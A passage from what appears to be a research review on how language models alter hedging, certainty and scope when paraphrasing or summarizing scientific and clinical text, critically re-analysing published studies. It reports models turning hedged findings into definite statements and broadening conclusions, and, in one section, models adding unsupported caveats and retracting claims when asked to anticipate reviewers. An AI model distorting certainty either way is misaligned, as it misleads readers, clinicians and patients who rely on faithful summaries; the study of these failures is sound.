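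These figures allow a rough correction for the judge's errors. If *p* is the true share of rewrites that change certainty, and the judge catches 95% of the changes and raises a false alarm on 13% of the rest, the measured rate is 0.95*p* + 0.13(1 − *p*). Solving for *p* lowers the models' averages from 30 to 49% to about 21 to 44%. The highest news rate, 75.3%, barely changes. The lowest rate in the table, 12.5% for GPT-5.4 nano's simplified X-ray sentences, could consist entirely of false alarms.

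The correction is rough because the judge had three options in that test but five later. The later options included "slightly" more certain, which may cause more false alarms. The test pairs also differed by only a few words, while real paraphrases change more. But three of the researchers agreed poorly about the pairs that were supposed to match, so some of the 13 false alarms may have been real changes.

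The news sentences written by journalists allow a more pessimistic check. If journalists never changed the certainty of a finding, then all of the 23.9% of their sentences that the judge flagged were false alarms. Even with that false alarm rate, the true rates for the models' news rewrites would be about 29 to 72%. This suggests that the judge's errors can't explain most of the news result, assuming the judge is no more error-prone on text written by models.

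Most of the changes in news rewriting are slight, which is a bigger concern than noise. If only rewrites rated "clearly" more or less certain count as changed, the rates fall to between 4.3 and 15.6%. Four of the five models still raised certainty 1.4 to 1.8 times as often as they lowered it. An older, less sensitive scorer also gave lower rates than the judge, at 29 to 42% for news and only 3 to 13% for X-ray sentences, so the X-ray rates are the least secure.

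Noise in the judge's verdicts probably also hid some real changes. Its verdicts were contradictory when the order changed for 7 to 13% of research paraphrases and 10 to 18% of news rewrites, and all of these counted as ties.

### Rewriting the same text five times

Text often goes through several rewrites before anyone reads it. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) had already studied how information drifts when models repeatedly process their own output, but not how certainty changes. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase its own paraphrase, up to five times, and compared every version with the original.

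Most of the change in research findings came in the first round, but X-ray sentences kept changing in later rounds, almost entirely toward more certainty. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences after one round and 40% after five. The share with lowered certainty stayed roughly flat for every model. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became effusions that "may be present" and then "are present".

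The growth is slower than simple compounding. If each round inflated 20% of the sentences still intact, 67% (1 − 0.8⁵) would be inflated after five rounds. Some sentences seem fairly safe however often a model rewrites them. Sentences with several hedges may be more vulnerable, since a model can weaken the hedging one step at a time. The X-ray sentences had about three times as many markers of uncertainty per 100 words as the research findings, which fits this idea but doesn't prove it.

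### Whole abstracts and reports

The part of the study closest to ordinary summarizing used 500 research abstracts from 2020 and the findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. Models paraphrased each abstract and summarized it in one sentence, as someone doing a literature review might. They also paraphrased the X-ray reports and wrote explanations of them for patients. The judge matched claims or sentences in the source with their counterparts in the model's version, then compared their certainty.

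Depending on the model, 15 to 25% of the matched claims from abstracts changed in certainty. Increases were 3.1 to 11.3 times as common as decreases, a much larger imbalance than for single sentences. In the reports, only 2 to 5% of the matched sentences changed in certainty, and increases were 0.9 to 4.6 times as common as decreases.

The researchers did not properly check this version of the judge against human judgments. They built 160 test pairs for the medical version, but they also used them to improve its prompt, and they built none for the abstracts. The rates cover only claims that have a counterpart in the rewritten text, so if a one-sentence summary drops a paper's most cautious finding, that finding doesn't count as distorted. The averages combine paraphrases and summaries, so they don't show whether the summaries were worse, or by how much.

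### When models add doubt

Newer models can also err toward too much caution, depending on the request. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, had 12 models revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT. They counted qualifications that nothing in the paragraph supported, such as a statement that the results "do not by themselves establish" a conclusion. The original paragraphs contained 0.04 of these per 100 words. When asked only to polish a paragraph, every model stayed close to that rate. When asked to make the paragraph hold up under peer review, GPT-6 Astra wrote 0.94 per 100 words and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 0.05. GPT-6 Astra also softened 38% of the original claims and retracted another 7.9%, for example by stating that the evidence did not establish them.

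Even three rounds of polishing added almost no unsupported doubt. But when models criticized a paragraph as a reviewer would and then revised it to address the criticism, three GPT models retracted 11 to 25% of the original claims in a single round. Claude Opus 5.5 retracted 1.2%.

Many of the retractions were reasonable. Two PhD students compared the full papers with the revisions GPT-6 Astra made when the request mentioned a reviewer's likely concerns. Both classed 18 changes as retractions, and they agreed that 13 of these were warranted and one was unnecessary. The added qualifications were less useful. Both students judged 36 of 60 qualifications from three models redundant. Even a warranted retraction is unfaithful to the paper if the revision presents it as the authors' own view.

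Liao and colleagues counted added doubt and softened or retracted claims. A model that polished a paragraph by deleting every "may" would score perfectly on these measures, so their results are compatible with the finding that paraphrasing tends to raise certainty. They show that the direction of the error depends on the model and the request, so a general correction such as "assume the AI version is too confident" would sometimes make the error worse.

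Evidence from published writing is also mixed. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging words in machine-learning abstracts fell 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, after language models became common. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) found that hedging declined in preprints on AI, statistics and quantitative biology but increased in medical preprints. Neither comparison separates the effect of AI rewriting from other changes in how scientists write.

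Doctors' corrections show what a professional changed in an AI draft, but not necessarily why. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared 62,811 sections of AI-drafted clinical notes with the final versions. In the passages they reworded, clinicians added hedges where there had been none in 4,803 sections and removed them in 3,135. But the clinicians' wording was also longer, and hedges per 100 words rose only from about 2.9 to 3.0, calculated from the paper's totals. Clinicians may also hedge for legal protection, or because they know something that the recorded conversation didn't contain.

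### A benchmark for clinical uncertainty

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, found far greater losses in medical text. They collected 1,200 documents, such as discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports. In these, a rule-based program found 9,184 pairs, each consisting of a medical condition or finding and the phrase that shows how certain the writer was about it. In "possible pneumonia", the cue is "possible" and the target is "pneumonia". Each pair has one of five levels:

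- certainly absent ("no evidence of")
- probably present ("likely")
- possibly present ("cannot exclude")
- indeterminate ("unclear")
- not asserted, meaning that the writer only mentions something to check for ("rule out")

Three models summarized the documents for the next clinician and, as a separate task, revised them into plain language for patients. The benchmark has five measures:

| Measure | Definition |
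|---|---|
| Target retained | Share of all pairs whose target still appears in the output |
| Uncertainty retained | Share of the retained targets that keep the same level of uncertainty |
| Certainty assertion | Share of the retained targets that lose their cue and become definite statements |
| Partial certainty | Share of the retained targets that move toward certainty without becoming definite |
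| Over-hedging | Share of the retained targets that move away from certainty |

With a basic prompt that didn't mention uncertainty, the results were as follows, in percent:

| Model and task | Target retained | Uncertainty retained | Certainty assertion | Partial certainty | Over-hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, revision | 33 | 34 | 45 | 4 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, revision | 47 | 39 | 43 | 4 | 2 |
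| gpt-oss-120b, revision | 48 | 38 | 43 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, summary | 55 | 43 | 42 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, summary | 50 | 46 | 38 | 5 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, summary | 53 | 44 | 38 | 6 | 2 |

Multiplying the first two measures gives the share of all pairs that survived with their uncertainty intact. It was 11% for Claude Haiku 4.5's revisions, 18% for the other two models' revisions, and 23 to 24% for the summaries. The missing pairs aren't all failures, because a good summary of a long hospital stay leaves out many minor findings. Certainty assertion is more worrying, since those targets were important enough to keep.

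BERTScore, a common measure of similarity in meaning, was 82 to 85% for all these outputs, so it barely reflected the problem. When Du and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash one pair at a time and asked for the level of uncertainty, it was right 78% of the time, so the main difficulty was not that models can't recognize uncertainty.

### Why the clinical results differ so much

Both studies tested Claude Haiku 4.5. In the sentence experiment, it raised the certainty of about 20% of X-ray sentences when paraphrasing. In the clinical benchmark, it turned 42 to 45% of the retained targets into definite statements. The model was the same, so the difference must come from the tasks or the scoring.

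The rates differ partly because the studies count different things. The benchmark looks only at targets that come with a cue, whereas half of the X-ray sentences in the other experiment were chosen because they already sounded certain. Models raised the certainty of 25 to 30% of the least certain X-ray sentences, which is closer to the benchmark's results. Counting sentences that were already certain also helps explain the very low rates for whole X-ray reports. Reports in that experiment had about six sentences each. If one or two of them were hedged, a 5% rate over all sentences could mean that as many as 16 to 32% of the hedged ones had changed.

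The tasks were also harder. The clinical documents averaged 572 words. A model that reorganizes the record of a whole hospital stay has more chances to separate a condition from its cue than one that rewords a single sentence. The sampling settings also differed, which may have raised the benchmark's rates.

But some of the measured loss may come from the scoring. Du and colleagues explain how they searched the outputs for targets, but not how they decided which level of uncertainty an output expressed. If they relied on their list of cues, "You do not have pneumonia" could count as a lost cue, even though it is a good sentence for a patient, because the cues for absence include "no" and "negative for" but not "not". More than a third of the pairs (3,233 of 9,184) are plain negations such as "no pneumonia". "We can't tell yet" would also fail to match the list. Such mismatches would affect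 plain-language revisions most, and revisions did score worse than summaries.

Two reviewers with medical backgrounds found that the extraction program had extracted 82% of a sample of pairs correctly, so nearly one pair in five may be wrong before any model is given the document. The published list also puts "possible" at two different levels. The four shares that describe retained targets should presumably add up to 100%, but they add up to only 84 to 92%, and the paper doesn't explain why.

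These models therefore probably turn clinical hedges into definite statements more often than the 20% found in the sentence experiment, but less often than the 38 to 45% found in the benchmark. Running the pairwise judge on the benchmark's outputs would narrow the range.

### Hedges are not ranges

Together, the experiments are strong evidence that models often change hedging words even when the task gives them no reason to. They are weaker evidence about uncertainty that writers express in other ways. *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (2021) found that the number of hedges in a sentence correlates only moderately (0.55) with how certain it sounds to readers. For example, a sentence calling for more research into whether a link is causal may contain no hedge.

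A bigger gap is in how the experiment by Belem and colleagues treats dropped numbers. One source sentence reported that bleeding made 4.7% of patients on one drug stop treatment, compared with 1.7% on another. A model rewrote this as "significantly more patients", without the percentages, and the judge scored the rewrite as slightly less certain than the source. Another source sentence gave the average scores of two patient groups and their standard deviations, which were about as large as the averages. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced all four numbers with "substantially superior", and the researchers list this as an example of inflated certainty. Both rewrites lost the size of the difference, but one counts as a decrease in certainty and the other as an increase.

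The same problem would arise if a model shortened the jobs study's "4 to 14%" to "up to 14%" but kept the "may". The clinical benchmark has no cue for a number, so it would record no loss. The pairwise judge might pick either version or rate them equal, but no verdict would show that the lower bound was missing. None of these experiments tests whether a summary keeps both ends of a range, keeps a projection's scenario condition, or reports a benefit alongside the harm it offsets.

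## Summaries of single studies: how far conclusions are broadened

A summary overgeneralizes when it states a conclusion more broadly than its source does. This can happen even if the summary keeps every hedge, for example when it applies a finding to more people than the study examined. The main evidence comes from *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), which compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the original abstracts and articles.

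### How to recognize a broad conclusion

Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three kinds of broad claim about a study's results:

- **Generics**, which refer to a whole category without a quantity such as "many" or "75%", as in "parental warmth is protective".
- **Present-tense results.** "The drug reduced pain" describes the people in a trial, while "the drug reduces pain" extends the result to people now.
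- **Recommendations**, such as turning a finding that a therapy helped patients into advice that doctors should offer it.

A text with at least one of these had a broad conclusion, and any other text had a narrow one. A model overgeneralized when its summary had a broad conclusion and the source didn't.

Hedging did not affect whether a conclusion was coded as broad. One abstract reported that aspirin resulted in more blood clots than enoxaparin among patients having a hip or knee replaced. LLaMA 3.3 wrote that the study "suggests that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin", which counts as broad despite the word "suggests". A judge that compares only how certain two texts sound, like the one in the rewriting experiments, could easily miss this change.

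Two researchers coded the texts, and a third, who didn't know where the summaries came from, coded 100 texts independently. Their agreement was between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect, compared with only 0.25 among people who compared the certainty of rewritten sentences. This is probably because a verb's tense is easier to identify than how certain a sentence sounds.

Half of the 200 abstracts came from four leading medical journals and half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts had a broad conclusion, compared with 88 of the 100 multidisciplinary ones. The medical abstracts therefore had many more conclusions that the models could broaden, and the study's best-known percentages come from the medical abstracts.

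### Large differences between models

The table shows how the six newer models, tested in March 2025, summarized the 100 medical abstracts when asked only for a summary.

| Model | Summaries with a broad conclusion | Broad only in the summary | Broad in the abstract too |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 71 | 18 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 48 | 17 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 29 | 17 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | 26 | 15 |
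| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | 22 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 14 | 17 |

LLaMA 3.3 broadened 71 of the 80 narrow abstracts, or 89%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 14, or 18%.

The paper's headline figure is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralized in 26 to 73% of cases. These numbers are percentage-point increases in the share of broad conclusions over the abstracts' 20%, across the three models and three prompts. With the plain prompt, the increases were 26, 45 and 69 points. The 73-point increase came from LLaMA 3.3 with a prompt that told it not to introduce inaccuracies.

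Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference between Claude's summaries and the original abstracts in how often they contained broad conclusions. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the odds of a broad conclusion (the share of texts with one divided by the share without) were 2.3 times those for the abstracts. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, is about 0.95 to 5.45, which is compatible with no broadening and with a lot of it. ChatGPT-4.5 had almost the same estimate, 2.4, but the paper lists it among six models that broadened conclusions significantly, even though its p-value of 0.047 is above the 0.025 threshold the researchers set for this analysis.

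They also concluded that newer models tended to do worse than older ones. In summaries of medical abstracts written with the plain prompt, the older models gave broad conclusions 19% of the time (Claude 2), 34% (GPT-3.5 Turbo), 50% (GPT-4 Turbo) and 51% (LLaMA 2). The rate rose with each newer version in the LLaMA and Claude families. In the GPT family, it rose to 65% with ChatGPT-4o, then fell to 41% with ChatGPT-4.5. Only the LLaMA comparison used the same kind of access and sampling setting for both versions. For the other two families, the researchers used the older models through a programming interface and the newer ones through the public chat sites, whose settings they couldn't see.

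All of these models are now old, and no direct replication on 2026 models seems to have appeared. In the online essay *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch describes trying the three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same kinds of broadening did not reliably appear, but the test used only one article, and Grawitch calls it anecdotal. There is also some evidence that the problem persists. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) found that newer systems repeatedly expanded the scope of claims when writing reports from many sources. The 2025 percentages are therefore not reliable estimates for current models, whose rates could be higher or lower.

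### Nearly five times the odds

For 100 full articles on clinical studies, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts describe new research for clinicians. These human summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain a broad conclusion. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were significantly more likely than the articles to contain one, and their odds of doing so were 4.85 times those of the human summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

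The paper's abstract describes the odds ratio of 4.85 as "nearly five times more likely", which overstates the difference because odds grow faster than shares. If 30% of the human summaries had a broad conclusion, that ratio would imply about 68% for the models, a little over twice as many. The paper also describes LLaMA 3.3's summaries as 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain a broad conclusion, but with the plain prompt the share rose from 20% to 89%, less than fivefold.

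The 4.85 figure also combines models with very different results. Of the 600 AI summaries in this comparison, 400 came from GPT-4 Turbo, the oldest of the three models. Its odds of broadening a conclusion were 2 to 6 times the human odds, depending on the test run and how the researchers accessed the model. The odds were 17 times the human odds for ChatGPT-4o and 29 times for DeepSeek. The comparison did not include Claude or LLaMA.

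### When is a broader claim an error?

Grawitch objects that what counts as an error depends on what a summary is for. Grawitch argues that abstracts are deliberately short and cautious, while discussion sections routinely go beyond them to explain what the results might mean, and that readers expect a summary to include some of that interpretation. On this view, a method that treats every step beyond the abstract's wording as an error can't separate exaggeration from reasonable inference.

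Peters and Chin-Yee concede that they did not judge whether any broad conclusion was justified, and that generics can make science easier to follow. But they reply that a user who asks only for a summary has not asked for a wider conclusion.

The paper's own data support the objection more than Grawitch claims. Its breakdown of changes by type for the older models shows that, with the plain prompt, GPT-4 Turbo introduced new generics in 51 of 200 summaries, moved from past to present tense in 41, and added recommendations in 5. The total number of overgeneralizing summaries was also 41. In all eight combinations of older model and prompt, this total equals the number of changes from past to present tense. The overall rate for these models therefore seems to measure little besides tense, which makes sense because generics are in the present tense by definition. This may also explain why so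 few medical abstracts had broad conclusions, since leading medical journals often report results in the past tense.

The measure treats a change from "reduced" to "reduces" the same as a far more serious loss. In one trial, dulaglutide at two specific doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index (BMI). LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. This omits the doses, the duration, the placebo comparison and the lack of effect on BMI, but the coding records only that the claim became broad. If the model had omitted the same details but kept the past tense, the summary might have counted as faithful.

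Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, suggest that a more useful test is whether readers can recover the context a summary removed. Readers can recover the scope of a claim that a drug "reduces" pain "in a trial of 300 adults", but if they read only that dulaglutide is effective and safe, they cannot tell that the trial lasted 26 weeks.

The objection also doesn't explain why the models differed so much. Given the same abstracts and prompt, one model broadened 89% of the narrow conclusions and another broadened 18%. If a good summary had to broaden the conclusion, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have failed most of the time, and so, presumably, would many of the experts at *NEJM Journal Watch*. It seems more likely that most of the broadening was unnecessary.

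### How people and models read "statins reduce cardiovascular events"

The wording of a conclusion matters more if some readers take unquantified claims to apply broadly. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested how people read such claims with 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. Each person saw 18 one-sentence conclusions from recent papers. Six were generics, or unquantified claims ("statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), six were in the past tense and six were hedged. Participants rated each conclusion's credibility and, on a five-point scale, how widely it applied, from "only to the people studied" to "all people". The researchers also gave the task to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, 50 times each.

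The table shows how each group rated the generics, in points above or below laypeople's ratings.

| Group | How widely it applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Scientists can therefore mean a generic statement narrowly when the public reads it more broadly. A model that rewrites a careful past-tense result as a generic makes this misunderstanding more likely.

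But the past tense may not do much to stop lay readers from overgeneralizing. When the wording changed from generic to past tense, psychologists' ratings of how widely a result applied fell by about half a point more than laypeople's did. Laypeople still thought that past-tense results applied broadly. The change of tense, which dominates Peters and Chin-Yee's overall rate, thus seems to matter more to experts than to the public. Lay readers may need an explicit statement of who took part and for how long.

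When people were asked how to report a statistically significant result of medium size, 64% of those who chose a wording preferred "this study suggests that", and 6% chose a generic statement with no qualifier. ChatGPT-5 selected the generic statement in 52% of its runs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 4%. Some people objected that "suggests" sounds weaker than the evidence, so a hedge meant to limit a claim's scope can also understate its support.

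High ratings from a model aren't necessarily mistakes. Decades of research support the claim about statins, and DeepSeek often justified its ratings by citing other evidence. The people and models also rated isolated sentences and didn't write summaries. Peters and colleagues suggest that models may produce so many generics because they rate them as credible, but the experiment doesn't test that.

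### One trial, three audiences

In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) tested somewhat newer models on a task where broadening could affect treatment. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarized 200 completed trials from the ClinicalTrials.gov registry (146 on cancer, 34 on mental health and 20 on type 2 diabetes). Each model wrote three summaries of every trial, one for clinicians, one for patients and one for payers, who decide which treatments to cover. This produced 1,800 summaries of 150 to 200 words each. Williams prompted the models to use only the trial record and to acknowledge missing data.

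One annotator scored 51 pairs on six dimensions, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness:

- **Factual accuracy:** correct numbers, such as effect sizes and percentages.
- **Outcome coverage:** the main outcomes are present, without key omissions.
- **Risk and safety:** adverse events appear accurately and in proportion.
- **Statistical integrity:** statements about significance and confidence intervals are correct.
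- **Unsupported claims:** nothing goes beyond what the trial data support.
- **Selective reporting:** positive and negative findings are in balance, without extra emphasis on favorable ones.

Unsupported claims were the main failure, with an average score of 1.55, which means at least 23 of the 51 summaries had the worst possible score. Factual accuracy had the next-lowest average, at 2.29. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) describes a similar pattern in journalism, where models mostly added interpretations that the documents didn't contain and seldom invented facts.

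The average for statistical integrity was 2.73, so between 7 and 14 of the 51 summaries had some fault. This is mildly reassuring about gross statistical errors, but it doesn't show that the models kept uncertainty ranges. The score combines significance with confidence intervals. Williams doesn't report how many records contained an interval, how many summaries repeated it, or whether leaving it out lowered the score, so a summary with no statistics might still do well.

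Selective reporting averaged 2.71, so between 8 and 15 of the 51 summaries fell short of a perfect score. Williams reads this as a tendency to present results favorably, though most summaries had a perfect score. The high average doesn't show that the models balance benefits against harms, because the record they were given had seven fields, including the primary outcomes and their results, but none for adverse events. If a trial's harms weren't among its listed outcomes, the models may have had nothing to omit. The definition of selective reporting also covers only extra emphasis on favorable results, so the score could miss an unduly alarming summary.

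With one annotator, there is no way to know whether someone else would have given similar scores. Each combination of model and audience also had fewer than six pairs on average, which is too few to compare models or audiences.

A small entailment model scored all 1,800 summaries. Such scores are meant to detect unsupported claims, but these had almost no correlation with the human scores for unsupported claims (−0.06). The sample is small enough that a modest correlation remains possible (95% interval roughly −0.33 to 0.22). The result fits the earlier evidence that small entailment models do little better than chance on summaries that paraphrase.

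Williams then tried to reduce errors by adding research abstracts to the prompt. A retrieval system searched 13,746 abstracts linked to trials in the registry and ranked them by similarity to each trial's title and description. Abstracts ranked higher if they were linked to the trial's drug or disease in a knowledge graph, a database connecting papers to drugs and diseases. The models received the top ten as background but still had to take all their information from the trial record. The graph ended in December 2020 and covered only 57% of the abstracts, so it did not help with many newer treatments.

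Retrieval raised the average entailment score by only 0.0125, from about 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of sentences that passed rose by 1.3 percentage points. With 1,800 pairs, even an increase this small is statistically significant. But the annotator scored only the original summaries, and the automatic score doesn't track unsupported claims, so there is no evidence that retrieval reduced the main failure.

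*Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* reports a more favorable result, finding "considerable levels of faithfulness" in summaries of cancer research. A panel of language models made most of those judgments, and human experts checked them independently. The two studies used different sources and scoring, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

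### Overstatement that the summary inherits

A model can also repeat an overstatement already in the source. On the medical abstracts, this explains only a fifth of LLaMA 3.3's broad conclusions but more than half of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. With the plain prompt, 141 of GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of all 200 abstracts had a broad conclusion, and in 100 of those cases the abstract had one too. The share of broad conclusions that come from the source therefore depends on how often abstracts in the field contain them, as well as on the model.

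Some of those broad conclusions may be justified, but others clearly go too far. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts in papers evaluating AI make a claim about AI as a class after testing particular models (95% interval 47.3 to 57.9%). The paper gives a hypothetical example in which a study tests one small model and concludes that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". A summary that accurately repeats this claim from the abstract would still mislead readers about the evidence.

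Abstracts may also sound more confident than the full papers. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) gave about 14,100 articles from eight journals to GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model rated how strongly each article stated its main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. In six of the journals, the discussion made the weakest claims. In the humanities and social science journals, the claims were similarly strong in all three sections.

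This counts against Grawitch's assumption that scientists are most restrained in abstracts, although the strength of a claim isn't the same as its breadth. It also means that a model given only the abstract may miss caveats in the full text. However, the ratings come from one model and one publisher's journals. Thelwall didn't compare them with human ratings, because the aim was to find out how a model interprets the text. Thelwall also didn't test whether summaries based on abstracts are more confident.

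Medical researchers have studied a more specific problem called spin, the presentation of a trial's results as more favorable than the evidence supports. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found spin in about 60% of abstracts from trials whose main result was not statistically significant. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues, 2026) reports that spin is most common in the conclusions. A summarizer that relies on an abstract's last sentences is therefore using the part most likely to contain spin.

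Yun and colleagues gave 22 models, all now old, 30 abstracts of cancer trials with spin and 30 versions that other researchers had rewritten to remove the spin. The models rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients on a scale from 0 to 10. Human experts had rated the treatments 0.71 points higher when they read the versions with spin, and the increase was larger for every model.

The models then wrote plain-language summaries of both versions. Three of the 22 models, chosen because they were good at detecting spin, rated the benefit from those summaries alone. Their ratings were 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original abstract contained spin. The direction of this effect was consistent, but its size is uncertain because the raters were more susceptible to spin than experts are. Some of the models could also recognize spin when asked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly identified whether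 an abstract contained it 97% of the time.

One of these abstracts shows that a confidence interval helps little if the surrounding text gives a different impression. Both versions reported a hazard ratio of 0.92 for the cancer getting worse, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 1.14. The original concluded that the new treatment was "at least as effective" as the old one, while the rewritten version concluded that it "was not more effective". The interval runs from a 26% lower risk to a 14% higher risk, and neither conclusion conveys this range well. A summary could closely match either abstract and still mislead readers about what the trial had established.

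### Which humans to compare with

Whether an AI summary is an improvement depends on what the reader would otherwise have read. The experts at *NEJM Journal Watch* write for other experts, which makes them a demanding standard. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that university press offices, which have more reason to attract attention, may overgeneralize more often. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) cites several studies showing that press releases tend to sensationalize the papers they describe. But in the rewriting experiments, the journalists' sentences changed the certainty of findings less often than the models' did.

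Coverage of Peters and Chin-Yee's own paper is an example of human overstatement. Utrecht University's press release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, states that models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, although the study had coded only how broad the conclusions were. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* then reported that versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify findings, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries. The comparison with human experts covered 600 of those summaries, none from a Llama model.

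## Numbers, ranges and scenario projections

Numbers should be easier to test than wording, because a program can search the source for each number. Researchers have studied wrong numbers in AI summaries since at least 2020. They have done much less work on numbers that are correct but incomplete, such as one end of a range or a projection without the scenario it assumes.

### Wrong numbers

Zhao, Cohen and Webber (2020), in *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, built a system that checks the dates, sums and other quantities in several drafts of a summary and ranks a draft higher if the source supports its quantities. In a preliminary test, people preferred the drafts that the system had moved up. But the system checks only the quantities that a draft contains, so if the source gives a range of "4 to 14%", a draft with "up to 14%" should pass as easily as one with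 the full range.

In *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization*, Cao, Raman and colleagues (2024) sorted numerical errors into four types. They had models summarize the section of companies' annual reports where managers discuss results. One researcher then checked every number in the summaries of 20 reports. The table gives each type of error as a percentage of the numbers checked.

| Error | What goes wrong | Claude 2.0 | Claude 2.1 | GPT-4 |
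|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated number | The report contains no basis for the number | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0 |
| Arithmetic error | The model adds loans of $300 million and $250 million and gets $600 million | 1.21 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Rounding error | The model rounds a figure wrongly | 0.40 | 1.19 | 1.64 |
| Context mismatch | A profit of $75 million becomes a debt of $75 million | 2.43 | 1.59 | 3.28 |
| Published total | | 6.48 | 3.97 | 5.74 |

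The right number in the wrong context was the most common error for all three models. But the percentages imply only 7 to 16 errors per model, out of about 250 numbers for each version of Claude and 122 for GPT-4. The four error types add up to the published total only for Claude 2.1. One of the published examples is also doubtful. A company reported that marketplace subscriptions brought in 89% of its revenue in both 2018 and 2017, and the summary gave 89% for 2018. Cao and colleagues list this as a context mismatch, but the company's report supports it.

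These models are now very old, so their exact error rates matter less than the fact that the four error types cover only numbers that appear in the summary. The reports contained about 480 numbers on average, while Claude 2.1's summaries contained about 12 and GPT-4's about 6. The error rates therefore don't cover the roughly 98 or 99% of numbers that the models left out.

### How often do ranges survive?

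No published work seems to count how often summaries keep both ends of a confidence interval or other range, at least among computer science preprints. The closest measure, the statistical integrity score Williams used for summaries of clinical trials, doesn't count intervals separately.

*Probing of Quantitative Values in Abstractive Summarization Models* (White, 2022) tested ranges in models' internal representations rather than in their written summaries. White gave eight summarization models ranges such as "27.3-65.1" and trained a small network to recover both endpoints from each model's representation of the text. With endpoints below 100, the errors were larger for all eight models than for a comparable model with random, untrained weights. With endpoints up to 999.9, they were larger for five. Those models are much smaller than today's, which can easily copy a range when asked. It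 is still unclear whether today's models keep ranges when a summary has to be short.

Directly counting how AI summaries report intervals would be fairly simple. Researchers could collect abstracts that report an interval, have models summarize them, and record whether each summary gives both ends of the interval, one end, only the point estimate, only a description in words, or none of these.

### Choosing words for a probability

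A summary can also replace numbers with words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested how well nine models choose such words. Each prompt listed 100 estimates of the probability of one event, such as a flood or a sighting of the northern lights. The model had to choose one phrase from each of two seven-phrase lists. The first list described how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and the second described how uncertain the prediction was, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain".

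The estimates came from 100 known distributions, which combined ten probabilities between 5% and 95% with ten levels of precision. The researchers repeated the test in six contexts and at ten temperatures (the setting that controls how much a model's choices vary), ten times each.

The researchers then scored how well a model's phrases followed the order of the numbers, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model lost points for getting the order wrong, such as calling a 35% risk "likely" and a 65% risk "unlikely", and for leaving some phrases unused. The researchers call this calibration, though not in the usual sense.

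GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood, followed by Qwen3 32B at 0.78 and Qwen3 4B at 0.70. No model scored above 0.40 for uncertainty. GPT-5.4 scored 0.37 on this measure, although it always gave the same answer to the same prompt.

Uncertainty scores were lower partly because every model used only a few moderate phrases, such as "somewhat certain", regardless of how precise the estimates were. A model that used only three of the seven phrases, even in perfect order, could score at most 0.65 under one version of the penalty for unused phrases and 0.56 under the other.

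But moderate phrases may have been reasonable. If the most likely probability was 45%, the middle 95% of the distribution ran from roughly 32 to 59% at the lowest precision and from 42 to 48% at the highest. A model lost points if it never used the phrase "completely uncertain", though few people would describe a range of 32 to 59% that way.

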